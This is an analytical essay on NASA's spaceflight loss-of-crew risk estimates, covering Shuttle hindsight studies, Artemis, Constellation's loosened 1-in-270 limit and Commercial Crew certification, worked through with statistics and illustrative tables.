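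Two losses in 135 flights are statistically compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 19 and 1 in 560, and the risk wasn't constant. The managers' figure of 1 in 100 fits that record quite well, since it gives a 39% chance of two or more losses, but in hindsight it was too low by a factor of ten for the early flights. We therefore can't tell from the total whether NASA understood the risk of any particular flight.

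The hindsight figures are also estimates. With a risk of 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, NASA should have expected to lose between two and three crews in the first 25 flights. It lost one. The chance of losing one or none was about 25%, so the crews may have been somewhat lucky or the figures somewhat too high. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites a later version of the study that puts the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12 instead of 1 in 9.

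Flight experience never confirmed the 1 in 90 estimate either. The Shuttle flew 22 times after the Columbia accident without losing a crew. The chance of that is 78% if the risk per flight is 1 in 90, and about 10% if it is 1 in 10. The vehicle had probably improved, but 22 flights are too few to show by how much.

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle program in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the early risk was. That is only partly fair, because Weatherwax's estimate was within a factor of four of the hindsight estimate. But an official with both analyses would have had no flight record to help choose between them, and that choice would have determined whether the Shuttle met a limit of 1 in 270.

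### What the risk evolution study measured

The hindsight figures come from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a study by NASA's safety staff in Houston. Hamlin used the risk model that NASA had built up over 30 years of flights to calculate the risk of the first flight and of later flights that followed major events or redesigns.

Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk changed in steps rather than falling a little with every flight. It hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main sources of risk. The large improvements came after the Challenger and Columbia accidents had made those sources obvious.

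According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, and smaller improvements followed. Then, starting with a mission in 1998, the risk rose by about 80% because more foam began to hit the orbiter, a result of NASA complying with a directive to stop using Freon when it applied foam to the external tank. The changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%.

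This curve shows how the estimated risk changed as NASA changed the vehicle and its operations, not what NASA knew at the time of each flight. *Shuttle Risk Progression by Flight*, a NASA summary of the analysis, explains that analysts used current knowledge to calculate the risk of the early vehicle. They held that knowledge fixed at its 2010 level for every flight. Groen also says that the curve follows design changes and not improvements in knowledge.

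Suppose a spacecraft has a known risk of 1 in 200 and a hidden flaw that adds another 1 in 50. Engineers discover the flaw after flight 30 and fix it after flight 35.

| Flights (illustrative) | Estimate made at the time | Estimate made in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40 |
| 31 to 35 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |
| 36 onward | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

Discovering the flaw changes only the middle column, while fixing it also changes the right-hand column. NASA's study corresponds to the right-hand column, which is calculated in hindsight. An official deciding whether to launch has only the estimates in the middle column, which are most favorable during the 30 flights when they are most wrong. The hindsight estimates can also be too optimistic, since they leave out any flaw that engineers never found.

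### How large the error usually is

Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the Shuttle's risk as if neither accident had happened, to find out what careful analysts could have known. Just before the 25th flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown, and before the 87th flight it was still about three times the assessed risk. So if the true risk to the Challenger crew was 1 in 10, even a careful, honest analysis would have given about 1 in 50.

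Other technologies show similar gaps. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets began with about ten times the risk that known problems could explain, and the American Atlas began with about three times. Delta had almost no gap because engineers had built it from Thor, an earlier rocket that failed on five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

Benjamin and colleagues add a comparison with nuclear power. A major American study predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation, and the world had three in about 15,000. That comparison is weaker because two of the accidents happened outside the United States, and even if the prediction had been correct, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more core melts in that time.

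Analysts have also overestimated risk. During Apollo, NASA hired General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely, and the company put it at less than 5%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. NASA succeeded on six of its seven attempts. The episode strengthened NASA's preference for good design over numerical risk analysis, which may help explain why it entered the Shuttle era with such poor estimates.

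If risk estimates for new vehicles are usually too optimistic, NASA's margin for unforeseen accidents could correct for that. Benjamin and colleagues suggest basing the size of that margin on how novel the system is and how the organization behaves. The last column below applies their ratios to a calculated risk of 1 in 270.

| Type of system | Unmodelled risk, as a multiple of modelled risk | Total risk |
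|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 in 270 |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | About 1 | 1 in 135 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety first | About 2 | 1 in 90 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety | About 4 | 1 in 54 |
| Extreme time pressure, and technology far beyond the organization's experience | Up to 9 | 1 in 27 |

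The table is useful, but it is based on only a few programs, and someone has to decide which row a new spacecraft belongs in. The third and fourth rows differ mainly in whether managers put safety ahead of cost and schedule. Nearly all managers would say they do, so a program that rates itself will tend to choose the smaller margin.

The margin also does not necessarily shrink by itself, because more flights make a vehicle safer only if someone acts on what is learned from them. Benjamin and colleagues fit a smooth curve on which the total risk halves after about 40 flights. On that curve, the Shuttle's risk should have fallen by about a third in its first 25 flights, but Hamlin found almost no improvement over that period.

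### What safe flights can demonstrate

A long enough run of safe flights would settle the question without any model. If the chance of losing the crew is *p* on every flight, and flights are independent, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is no worse than 1 in 270, NASA needs a run so long that a capsule with exactly that risk would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

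(1 − 1/270)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that works is 808. If one crew died along the way, the total needed would rise to about 1,280 flights.

The same equation gives the highest risk that is still plausible after *n* safe flights, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Flights without a loss | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | About 1 in 4.5 |
| 20 | About 1 in 7 |
| 100 | About 1 in 34 |
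| 808 | 1 in 270 |

By mid-October 2026, SpaceX's Crew Dragon had completed 20 crewed flights without losing anyone. A 21st, which launched four people to the International Space Station on October 1, was under way (Low 2026, *NASA’s SpaceX Crew-13 Launches to International Space Station*). At 95% confidence, 20 safe flights rule out a risk worse than about 1 in 7, but they are compatible with both 1 in 10 and NASA's limit of 1 in 270. Showing at the same confidence that Dragon meets that limit would take 808 flights without a loss, or roughly 250 more years at about three flights a year.

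Even a count of 20 overstates the relevant experience, because some of those flights were short private trips, while the requirement covers 210 days, most of them spent docked to the station, where debris can hit the capsule. Counting only NASA's 12 completed operational missions to the station gives a bound of about 1 in 4.5.

The Shuttle's early record is a good reason to take these bounds seriously. Before Challenger's last launch, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which is more flights than Dragon has made with crew so far. Those flights ruled out only risks worse than about 1 in 8.5, so the risk of 1 in 10 later estimated in hindsight was still possible.

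NASA has more evidence about some parts of the flight. Dragon launches on the Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown nearly 700 times by October 2026, mostly without a crew. NASA therefore knows much more about the rocket than it could learn from 20 crewed launches. But the rocket's record provides no evidence about the capsule's heat shield or parachutes, and very little about whether an abort would work.

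It can take far fewer flights to show that a vehicle is unsafe than to confirm that it is safe. If Dragon had lost two crews in its first 20 flights, a true risk of 1 in 270 would have been very hard to believe, because a capsule with that risk would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of such a record. But if NASA required 808 flights without a loss, it would reject most vehicles that met its safety requirement, since even a capsule with a risk of 1 in 540, twice as safe as NASA requires, has only a 22% chance of completing that many.

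When NASA said in 2020 that Dragon met its loss-of-crew requirement, it was therefore reporting the result of a calculation. Events since then have not contradicted that claim, but they could not have confirmed it either.

### Why NASA gave no number for Artemis II

At a briefing on March 12, 2026, reporters repeatedly asked NASA about the risk four astronauts would face on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of the Orion capsule and the Space Launch System rocket. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," said Lori Glaze, who headed NASA's exploration work, as Wall reported. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said NASA was avoiding probabilities because it had so little data.

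Honeycutt offered some rough comparisons. He said about half of new rockets succeed on their first flight, and a program that launches regularly might expect about one failure in 50 on its second or third flight. He placed Artemis II between the two because it came about three and a half years after Artemis I. Honeycutt was talking about how often a flight goes as planned, so his range is not really comparable to the inspector general's figures of 1 in 30 and 1 in 40 for a Moon landing, which are tolerances for losing the crew, although Wall calls them consistent.

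Scarce data can't fully explain NASA's reluctance to give a figure. According to Wattles's *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment*, NASA put the chance of losing the capsule at 1 in 125 before Artemis I, when Orion and its rocket had never flown together. By 2026, NASA had more data but was less willing to give a figure. Honeycutt said that it had pursued such assessments, "but I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality". He also doubted the models' conclusion that debris is the biggest danger. Artemis I may well have made officials more cautious, because its heat shield unexpectedly chipped in more than 100 places.

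Honeycutt's caution is easy to defend because a single figure would have seemed far more precise than it was. NASA could still have published a range and the main reasons for its width. Because it published neither a figure nor a range, it left no prediction to compare with later evidence. NASA also showed that officials can approve a crewed flight without treating a published loss-of-crew estimate as the deciding test. Wattles reports that the readiness review ended without dissent.

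Artemis II launched on April 1 and splashed down safely on April 10, after NASA had chosen a steeper re-entry to reduce stress on the heat shield (Los Angeles Times, *Artemis II astronauts safely splash down off San Diego coast*, 2026).

One successful flight, though, is very weak evidence that any estimate is accurate. Suppose that before launch someone thought a risk of 1 in 10 and a risk of 1 in 240 were equally likely. The flight would have a 90% chance of succeeding in the first case and a 99.6% chance in the second. After the safe return, that person should raise the probability that the risk was 1 in 240 from 50% to about 53%.

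Engineers learned much more from the heat shield than from the crew's survival. FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?* reported NASA's findings that the shield had lost much less charred material than on Artemis I and that its behavior matched ground tests that heat samples of the material. NASA (2026) said in October that further analysis confirmed this. Engineers now have good reason to trust their understanding of one dangerous component on that kind of re-entry, but they have learned much less about the total risk.

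### What an unreliable estimate is still good for

Bill Gerstenmaier, who warned that engineers could game the loss-of-crew figure, also said he had no better method to use "as an absolute measure of safety", SpaceNews reported. Most defenders of the calculation make the weaker claim that it helps engineers compare designs and find the largest sources of risk, even if the total is wrong. Hamlin concludes from the Shuttle that a new program needs to know what drives its risk, and that a comprehensive assessment can help it concentrate its time and money on those risks.

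Comparisons of loss-of-crew estimates work well when two designs share most of their uncertainties, because the shared errors cancel out. They work less well when the designs are very different. Suppose a capsule built from new technology has a calculated risk of 1 in 400, and one built from proven parts has a calculated risk of 1 in 250. If unmodelled risks make the true risk five times the calculated figure for the new capsule and twice the calculated figure for the other, the true risks are 1 in 80 and 1 in 125, so the new capsule is more dangerous despite its lower calculated risk.

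The list of largest risks can also be wrong. Before Challenger, by the figures above, about four fifths of the Shuttle's risk came from hazards that analysts had missed or underrated. If NASA had eliminated every risk that a detailed assessment of the time would have shown, the total risk would have fallen only from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 12.5.

Benjamin and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, because a broad fix for a known problem, unlike a narrow fix for one scenario, can also protect against unknown problems. After the Columbia accident, NASA began scanning the Shuttle in orbit for damage from foam, and the scans could also reveal damage from orbital debris.

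Loss-of-crew estimates can omit a risk entirely. The Shuttle's risk model left out software errors until Orr, who worked on the flight software, helped with an analysis that led to their inclusion. In September 1981, all four main computers locked up while the crew training for the second flight was simulating an emergency landing in Spain. The first crew had already flown with the same error. The backup computer took over in the simulator, and the error could cause trouble only if all three main engines failed, with the last two failing about 0.9 to 1.4 seconds apart, so the danger to the first flight was small.

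NASA later estimated the total software risk on the Shuttle's first flight at 1 in 600. That was only about 2% of the overall risk, so leaving it out would hardly have changed the total. For a capsule that has to meet a limit of 1 in 270, the same omission would leave out a risk equal to 45% of the limit. As vehicles get safer, NASA's estimates therefore have to become more complete to stay equally accurate.

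### How close to a limit an estimate can be trusted

An inaccurate estimate can still show that a design is far over the limit. This would be true, for example, if estimates were as likely to be too high as too low and nine out of ten fell within a factor of three of the truth. Those assumptions are optimistic, since the early Shuttle estimates put the risk far too low.

| Calculated risk (illustrative) | Chance that the true risk is worse than 1 in 270 |
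|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 67% |
| 1 in 300 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |

Loss-of-crew estimates are accurate enough to identify designs that fall far short of a limit, but not to separate those that narrowly miss it from those that narrowly meet it. NASA would be right to stop a design estimated at 1 in 50 until it improved. But if it rejected every design estimated at 1 in 200 and accepted every design estimated at 1 in 300, it would often reject designs that were safe enough and accept designs that were not. When a design narrowly misses the limit, the reasons for the shortfall deserve more attention than its size.

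Data on more common failures could narrow that uncertain band long before any vehicle reaches 808 flights. The risk model also includes events that happen often enough to check, such as a thruster failing or a valve sticking. If analysts predict a thruster fault on one flight in ten, they should expect about two in 20 flights. Eight faults would show that the model was badly wrong, even if every crew came home. Analysts would have to record their predictions before the flights so that nobody could adjust the model afterward to match the results.

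NASA could also pool the records of several vehicles. If four spacecraft each had an estimated loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 270, each would need only about 200 safe flights to support that figure as the average for the group, but one of them could still be dangerous.

A quicker check would be to have two teams assess the same capsule independently. If one estimated the risk at 1 in 35 and the other at 1 in 10,000, as happened with the Shuttle, NASA would know before the first launch that neither figure could support a limit. Agreement would be more encouraging, but both teams could still have missed the same flaw.

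## Whether the limit should change when a design cannot meet it

A design can also miss its limit because the limit was wrong. Constellation started with a loss-of-crew requirement of 1 in 1,000. After engineers found that its spacecraft couldn't meet that requirement, NASA loosened it to 1 in 270, which allows nearly four times as much risk. The change could be seen as correcting a mistake or as excusing a disappointing design.

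### How 1 in 1,000 became 1 in 270

The stricter figure came from NASA's Astronaut Office. In May 2004, 15 months after the Columbia accident, the office asked for a risk of no more than 1 in 1,000 during ascent, about a tenth of the Shuttle's. In 2005, a NASA study of rockets and spacecraft for a return to the Moon excluded a long stay at the space station from its risk figures. The Constellation program then adopted 1 in 1,000 as its requirement.

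By March 2009, NASA had recognized that the Orion capsule and Ares I, the rocket that was to launch it, could not achieve a loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 1,000. The new requirement was 1 in 270, and analysts assessed the design at 1 in 231. Aviation Week and Fox Business seemed to disagree about Constellation's limit, but because it changed, both may have been right at different dates. Commercial Crew probably inherited its 1 in 270 requirement from Constellation.

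Leaving out the station stay matters because debris can hit a docked capsule for months. Suppose debris made up 35% of the 1-in-231 risk, or about 0.0015, nearly all of it from the time at the station. If the original limit of 0.001 covered everything except the stay, adding the debris risk would raise it to about 0.0025, or 1 in 400. NASA raised the limit further, to 0.0037, or about 1 in 270. Other dangers of a long stay, such as equipment that won't restart after months of disuse, could explain some of the remaining 0.0012.

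The change looks better if the 1 in 1,000 limit applied only to ascent, as the astronauts intended. NASA's 2010 limits for commercial capsules fit this reading, since they kept 1 in 1,000 for ascent and allowed just enough risk in orbit to account for debris. In that case, the astronauts got what they asked for, and Constellation's mistake was to apply a limit meant for a few minutes of flight to a mission of about seven months.

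NASA already knew roughly what the design could achieve when it chose the new figure, so officials had a reason to be lenient. They still set a stricter requirement than the design's own estimate of 1 in 231, which gave Orion and Ares I 17% more risk than the new figure allowed.

### The advisory panel's debate in July 2010

In 2010, NASA set a threshold looser than the requirement and a long-term goal stricter than it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2010* (2011) gives the threshold for a 210-day station mission as 1 in 150 and the goal as 1 in 750. Both were looser than Constellation's original figure.

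Because the requirement came first here, the margin for unforeseen accidents is the gap between it and the threshold, about 0.003, or four fifths of the calculated risk. If the risk of such accidents were as large as Benjamin and colleagues suggest assuming for new technology built under significant time pressure, a capsule that just met the 1 in 270 requirement would be far riskier than the threshold allows.

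The panel's members disagreed about the figures at their July meeting, according to the minutes. Joseph Dyer, the chairman and a retired Navy vice admiral, and John Frost argued that programs let safety fall to the threshold. They feared that if NASA would tolerate a risk of 1 in 150, it would get something close to that. They wanted the numbers to reflect what good designs can do.

A company with a fixed-price contract has a strong reason to behave as they feared, because it pays for any extra safety out of its own profit. In its report for that year, the panel warned that when such a contract covers a complex, risky program, the company cuts costs and employees come under pressure to provide "less time, less quality, and less safety". It gave the example of the Navy's A-12 aircraft program, which was still in litigation after almost 20 years.

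Constellation is mixed evidence for Dyer and Frost's argument. Its engineers had a limit of 1 in 1,000 and did not come close to meeting it, so a demanding limit was not enough. But they might have settled for a risk well above 1 in 231 if NASA had asked for only 1 in 150 from the start.

George Nield preferred a threshold near the performance that spacecraft had already demonstrated, with an ambitious goal beyond it. NASA could enforce such a threshold. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote that crossing the threshold would "normally result in program cancelation". Officials are unlikely to cancel a program for missing a level of safety that no spacecraft has ever reached. However, missing the goal would carry no comparable penalty, so a program could stay just inside the threshold for decades while it made small improvements.

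NASA's scheme broadly resembles Nield's proposal, but 1 in 150 was more than twice as strict as the Shuttle's record by then. Dyer and Frost's principle best fits the middle requirement, which specifies what engineers should build. But their principle can also justify loosening a number. If no good design can reach 1 in 1,000, that number doesn't reflect what good designs can do.

Deborah Grubbe warned that 1 in 300 and nearby values may mean much the same. Suppose again that nine estimates in ten fall within a factor of three of the truth, and that the errors for different designs are independent. If analysts estimate the risk at 1 in 270 for one design and 1 in 231 for another, the first has only about a 57% chance of being safer. If the estimates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 270, that chance rises to about 92%. Grubbe was therefore right that Orion's shortfall against the new requirement meant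 little, but her argument does not apply to the move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270.

The panel as a whole welcomed the separate levels, partly because it agreed that such criteria are "not a binary decision gate". But it was unhappy with the values because it had expected a larger improvement over the Shuttle, given the Shuttle's old design and many different jobs. It also worried that the figures left out unforeseen hazards.

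The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel recommended that NASA reconsider whether the criteria represented the best safety that future spacecraft could reasonably provide, document its reasons for each level, and explain them by comparison with risks that people had accepted before. NASA replied formally on May 3, 2011, and the panel closed the recommendation on December 14, according to the panel's running list. The requirement stayed at 1 in 270. The panel had stopped pressing the point, but NASA had not necessarily persuaded it.

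### Whether two fixes would have been enough

Frost argued that the excess risk of Ares I and Orion came from two areas, both fixable. If he was right, NASA had less reason to move the limit, because it could have fixed the design instead.

The claim can be checked by taking debris as 35% of the 1-in-231 risk and the parachutes as 27%.

| Change to the design (illustrative) | Remaining risk | Meets 1 in 270? | Meets 1 in 1,000? |
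|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 231 | No | No |
| Debris risk cut by about 41% | 1 in 270 | Just | No |
| Parachute risk cut by about 54% | 1 in 270 | Just | No |
| Both cut in half | 1 in 335 | Yes | No |
| Both removed entirely | 1 in 608 | Yes | No |

Frost's claim holds up well against the new requirement. A large improvement in either area would have been enough to meet it, and moderate improvements in both would have exceeded it. NASA would have had little justification for loosening the number again to 1 in 231.

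The claim fails under the old requirement. Even with perfect parachutes and no debris, the other hazards alone add up to about 0.0016, which is over the limit of 0.001. Engineers would have had to cut those hazards by nearly 40% as well. The same design would also have missed the long-term goal of 1 in 750.

This doesn't prove that 1 in 1,000 was impossible. A different capsule on a different rocket might have had fewer of those other hazards, and NASA might have chosen one in 2005 if its study had included the months at the station. By 2009, starting again would have caused years of delay. An official could reasonably reject that delay, but doing so would be a decision to accept more risk and shouldn't be described as the discovery of an error.

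### The limits for the first Moon landings

NASA's loss-of-crew thresholds for the first two Artemis landings are 1 in 40 for lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole trip. The whole-trip threshold allows five times as much risk as the 2010 threshold for station flights.

Spaceflight Now does not explain the choice of 1 in 30. The thresholds probably came from studies of what spacecraft could achieve. *Probability of Loss of Crew Achievability Studies for NASA's Exploration Systems Development* describes how NASA has estimated crew risk for missions beyond low Earth orbit. Analysts typically make these estimates at the concept stage, "when little more than a general idea of the mission is known". NASA also uses the probability of losing the crew as a design requirement.

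Such a study is a sensible start, but it can't show that a landing is worth the risk. Suppose analysts estimate that a lunar mission can achieve a loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 45, and officials raise that by half as an allowance, setting the threshold at 1 in 30. If the analysts had estimated 1 in 25, the same procedure would have set the threshold at about 1 in 17. The astronauts would face much more danger, although nobody had decided that going to the Moon justified it.

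New Space Economy reported that current estimates put SpaceX's Starship lander within both thresholds. Officials may have set the thresholds at the levels of risk they expected a lander to have, which would make this result less reassuring.

Those estimates may also be incomplete. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports remaining gaps in NASA's crew survival analyses, which, according to Spaceflight Now, include what might happen after a catastrophe that the crew initially survives. A lander crew can't count on the rescue that Commercial Crew companies could assume, so a 1 in 200 chance of stranding them would use up a fifth of the 1 in 40 limit.

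A threshold can weaken even if the number stays the same. Crossing the 2010 threshold would normally have ended a program, whereas Bayt's rules require only a report to the Administrator. If the Artemis thresholds work the same way, a lander assessed at 1 in 25 would have to be reported, but NASA could still decide to fly it without changing the 1 in 30 threshold.

The landers are also on firm-fixed-price contracts, the kind that worried the panel in 2010. The contracts have controlled costs well so far. NASA OIG found that SpaceX's had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%. But NASA would probably have to pay for the change if it asked for a safer lander now, while loosening a limit would cost it nothing. NASA is also trying to speed up development of both landers for a 2028 landing, which gives everyone involved another reason to prefer a looser limit.

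### Changing the mission instead of the number

On February 25, 2026, the advisory panel warned that NASA's plan for Artemis III, then meant to be the first landing, contained too many firsts to be an acceptable risk (Turner, 2026, *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin*). Two days later, Administrator Jared Isaacman announced that Artemis III will instead stay in Earth orbit, where Orion will meet one or both of the landers. NASA hopes to attempt two landings in 2028.

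The panel's warning probably wasn't the main cause. NASA could hardly have redesigned the program in two days, and Turner writes that SpaceX had privately told the agency in the fall of 2025 that its lander couldn't carry a crew to the surface by June 2027. The panel may still have influenced the plan through earlier meetings with officials.

The new plan shows that NASA can respond to excessive risk without repairing the hardware or loosening a limit. Suppose the first docking between Orion and a lander has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious problem. Near the Moon, such a problem might kill the crew one time in ten, which adds 1 in 200 to the risk of the mission. In Earth orbit, where the crew can get home quickly, it might kill them one time in a hundred, which adds 1 in 2,000. If engineers fix any problem found there, the later landing crew avoid most of the danger.

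However, if the extra flight's other hazards together have a 1 in 240 chance of killing the crew, they cancel out nearly all of the reduction in risk on the first landing. The test would then be worthwhile mainly because engineers could find other flaws and later crews would benefit too.

An agency that loosens its limits when a mission turns out to be harder than expected should also tighten them when a mission becomes safer. Otherwise, it is doing more than correcting errors. The inspector general's staff finished their audit before the redesign, so the thresholds they reported apply to the old plan. If a docking test reduced the risk of the first landing by 0.0045, the reasoning that produced a limit of 1 in 30 would now produce one of about 1 in 35.

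The panel's other concern for Artemis in 2026, refueling the lunar lander, is harder to express as crew risk. *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (SatNews, October 2026) reported that the panel wanted NASA to review the program's architecture. Starship needs an estimated 10 to 20 tanker flights to fill up before it leaves for the Moon. If each flight has a 98% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 82% for 10 flights and 67% for 20.

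A lost tanker probably wouldn't hurt anyone, because the astronauts would still be on Earth. The refueling problem could therefore delay the program for years without much changing the calculated risk to the crew. It could still make the crew less safe indirectly, if managers who had waited through several failed campaigns became reluctant to delay again over a doubtful valve.

The panel's chair, Susan Helms, also commended NASA's "impressive efforts in 2025" to improve its management of risk, in a statement the agency released this year. Her praise is consistent with the panel's criticism of the mission plan, because better risk management doesn't make a bad plan safe.

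### Telling a correction from a relaxation

A requirement is mistaken if it would be wrong for every design. Every capsule that spends 210 days at the station faces debris, so a limit set without accounting for the stay needs correcting, whoever builds the capsule. Unreliable parachutes are a fault of one design, so if NASA raises the limit to allow for them, it is relaxing the requirement rather than correcting it.

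By this test, Constellation's change was probably part correction and part relaxation, if the 1 in 1,000 was ever meant to cover the whole flight apart from the station stay. Debris justifies a move to about 1 in 400 at most. Even that is generous, because it accepts all of the debris risk in Orion's design, and a better-protected capsule would have less. The further move to 1 in 270 added about 0.0012 to the allowed risk, nearly the same as the parachutes' share. The match may be a coincidence, but to justify that part of the change, NASA would need a reason that also applied to other capsules.

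The most useful evidence would be a dated document from when NASA first set the limit, stating which phases of flight the limit covered and how officials chose it. Such a document from 2005 would have let anyone check whether 1 in 1,000 was for ascent or for a whole mission. Without that check, people can reinterpret the old number to suit the new one.

People outside the program should do the analysis behind the new limit, preferably before they know how the current design scores, and they should include several possible designs. NASA should also record what meeting the old limit would have required. If engineers could have reached 1 in 400 with 200 kilograms of extra shielding and a six-month delay, and officials decided against it, then the officials relaxed the limit, whatever they called the document that changed it.

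NASA may still be right to relax a limit if it has only one spacecraft, or if the improvement would cost far more than it is worth. In those cases, a waiver is better than a new requirement, which would give every later designer the same concession. If the requirement itself is mistaken, NASA should rewrite it. Otherwise it would have to grant a waiver to every capsule it bought, and officials would soon stop taking waivers seriously.

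The "formalized and documented rationale" that the advisory panel requested in 2010 would have provided much of this evidence. NASA could publish such a rationale for the Moon landings now, while Starship's estimates are within both thresholds and nobody needs a looser limit.

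## How Commercial Crew went from a forecast shortfall to certification

When Constellation's engineers missed a limit, NASA replaced it with a looser one. In Commercial Crew, NASA kept the limit at 1 in 270 throughout. For several years it expected both companies to miss that limit, but it eventually recorded that both had met it, without waiving the overall requirement.

Safer hardware may explain only some of that improvement. NASA changed parts of the calculation along the way, and its officials disagreed about which version counted.

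### How the limits fit together

NASA carried the loss-of-crew requirement of 1 in 270 over from Constellation "to keep an even playing field", according to panel minutes that NASASpaceflight quotes. The requirement covers a 210-day mission.

The other two limits in NASA's requirements document are 1 in 200 for the company's vehicle by itself and 1 in 500 for ascent and entry. According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2017* (2018), operational mitigations such as inspections in orbit must lower the overall risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 270.

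The 1 in 500 figure covers ascent and entry combined in both the 2015 and 2017 versions of NASA's document. Ed Mango applied it to each phase separately in the interview that Boing Boing reprinted. He spoke before the first version, dated December 8, 2011, so he may have been describing a draft.

The two readings leave very different amounts of risk for the months in orbit.

| | 1 in 500 covers both phases | 1 in 500 covers each phase |
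|---|---|---|
| Ascent and entry together | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |
| Left for orbit, before mitigations | 0.0030, or 1 in 333 | 0.0010, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Left for orbit, after mitigations | 0.0017, or 1 in 587 | Nothing, since 0.0040 is already over 1 in 270 |

On the correct reading, a company that uses its whole allowance depends on the mitigations to remove about 43% of the risk in orbit. That is a large reduction to expect from inspections. If debris made up 80% of the orbital risk and inspections helped only with debris, they would have to remove 54% of the debris risk.

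Crews normally change over about every 180 days, which lowers the risk slightly. If all orbital risk grew with time, a capsule that used exactly these allowances would have a loss-of-crew risk of about 1 in 289 on a normal mission.

A capsule can meet two of the limits and miss the third. Suppose its risk is 0.0023 for ascent and entry and 0.0027 in orbit, and inspections cut the orbital risk to 0.0014. The capsule meets the 1 in 200 limit without inspections and the 1 in 270 limit with them, but its ascent and entry risk of about 1 in 435 is too high, and inspecting the docked capsule for debris damage can't reduce it.

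### The forecasts from 2015 to early 2018

By 2015, the program had concluded from further studies that the companies couldn't meet 1 in 270, mainly because of debris, according to NASASpaceflight. The program listed the expected shortfall among its top risks from that year on.

NASA revised the clause in March 2015, raising the companies' own limit to 1 in 200, which allowed their hardware 35% more risk. NASA said the limit should be one that "the commercial provider alone" could manage, which is fair, because neither company controls the cameras on the station. The same reasoning would apply to any capsule that docks there, so the change looks more like a correction than a concession to one weak design. But NASA made it at about the time the program was concluding that the old limit could not be met, and the crew are as safe as before only if the station's precautions remove the added risk.

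SpaceNews reported that when the advisory panel gave its public warning in May 2017, members also said the companies were making good progress on safety.

NASA sounded more confident by the autumn. Lisa Colloredo, the program's deputy manager, told a committee of the NASA Advisory Council on November 29 that Boeing and SpaceX were making good progress toward the 1-in-270 requirement. NASA expected them to meet it or come close, according to SpaceNews.

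Six weeks later, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was more pessimistic. It wrote that neither company appeared likely to achieve 1 in 500 for ascent and entry, and that both would find it hard to reach 1 in 200 overall without mitigations. The two forecasts are compatible, because "come close" could still mean falling short, and a capsule like the one in the last example could meet Colloredo's number but miss one of the panel's.

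Despite the expected shortfall, the panel told NASA to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and to consider the "rationale and environments used to derive the original requirements" in doing so. NASA had set the requirement before it updated its model of orbital debris, so the panel was probably suggesting that a shortfall caused by the new model should matter less than one caused by a bad design.

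### Four ways to judge one requirement

GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (July 2018) compares how four NASA offices planned to judge whether a capsule passed. The offices differed on the limit, whether to count inspections, and which debris model to use. The model NASA introduced in 2014 covers a wider range of orbits and debris sizes and accounts for the debris's density, and it made the limit harder to meet.

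The last column illustrates the effect with an invented capsule that has a risk of 0.0023 from everything except debris. Its debris risk is 0.0012 under the former model and 0.0030 under the updated model, and inspections halve that risk in either case. The other columns come from GAO.

| Who judges | Limit | Debris model | Inspections count? | Result (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | Updated | Yes | 1 in 263, passes |
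| Program office | 1 in 270 | Former | No | 1 in 286, passes |
| Contracting officer, for Boeing | 1 in 270 | Former | No | 1 in 286, passes |
| Contracting officer, for SpaceX | 1 in 270 | Updated | No | 1 in 189, fails |
| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | Updated | No | 1 in 189, fails |

The same hardware would comply with Boeing's contract but violate SpaceX's. The looser limit can also be harder to meet. A limit of 1 in 200 allows 0.0013 more risk than 1 in 270, so if the updated model raises the estimated debris risk by more than 0.0013, 1 in 200 on that model is harder to meet than 1 in 270 on the old one.

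GAO described two ways the offices could contradict each other. The program might find that both capsules missed 1 in 270 while the agency review, which counted inspections, found that they met 1 in 150. Or the program might pass Boeing using the former debris model while the agency review failed it using the updated one. In the second case, the invented capsule would fail at 1 in 150 only if the updated model put the debris risk at more than seven times the former model's estimate.

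Under a May 2011 safety memo, a loss-of-crew risk worse than 1 in 150 would start a review of whether to terminate the program. A capsule at 1 in 200 would therefore miss its contract requirement by a wide margin without starting that review.

GAO also objected that the program's chief safety officer was both a manager in the program and its independent safety authority. NASA separated the two roles that same month.

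GAO recommended that the safety chief, the head of human spaceflight, the program manager and the contracting officer agree in writing, before the certification reviews, on how NASA would determine its tolerance for crew risk. NASA agreed only in part, replying that the program was ultimately accountable for ensuring the companies met the 1 in 270 requirement.

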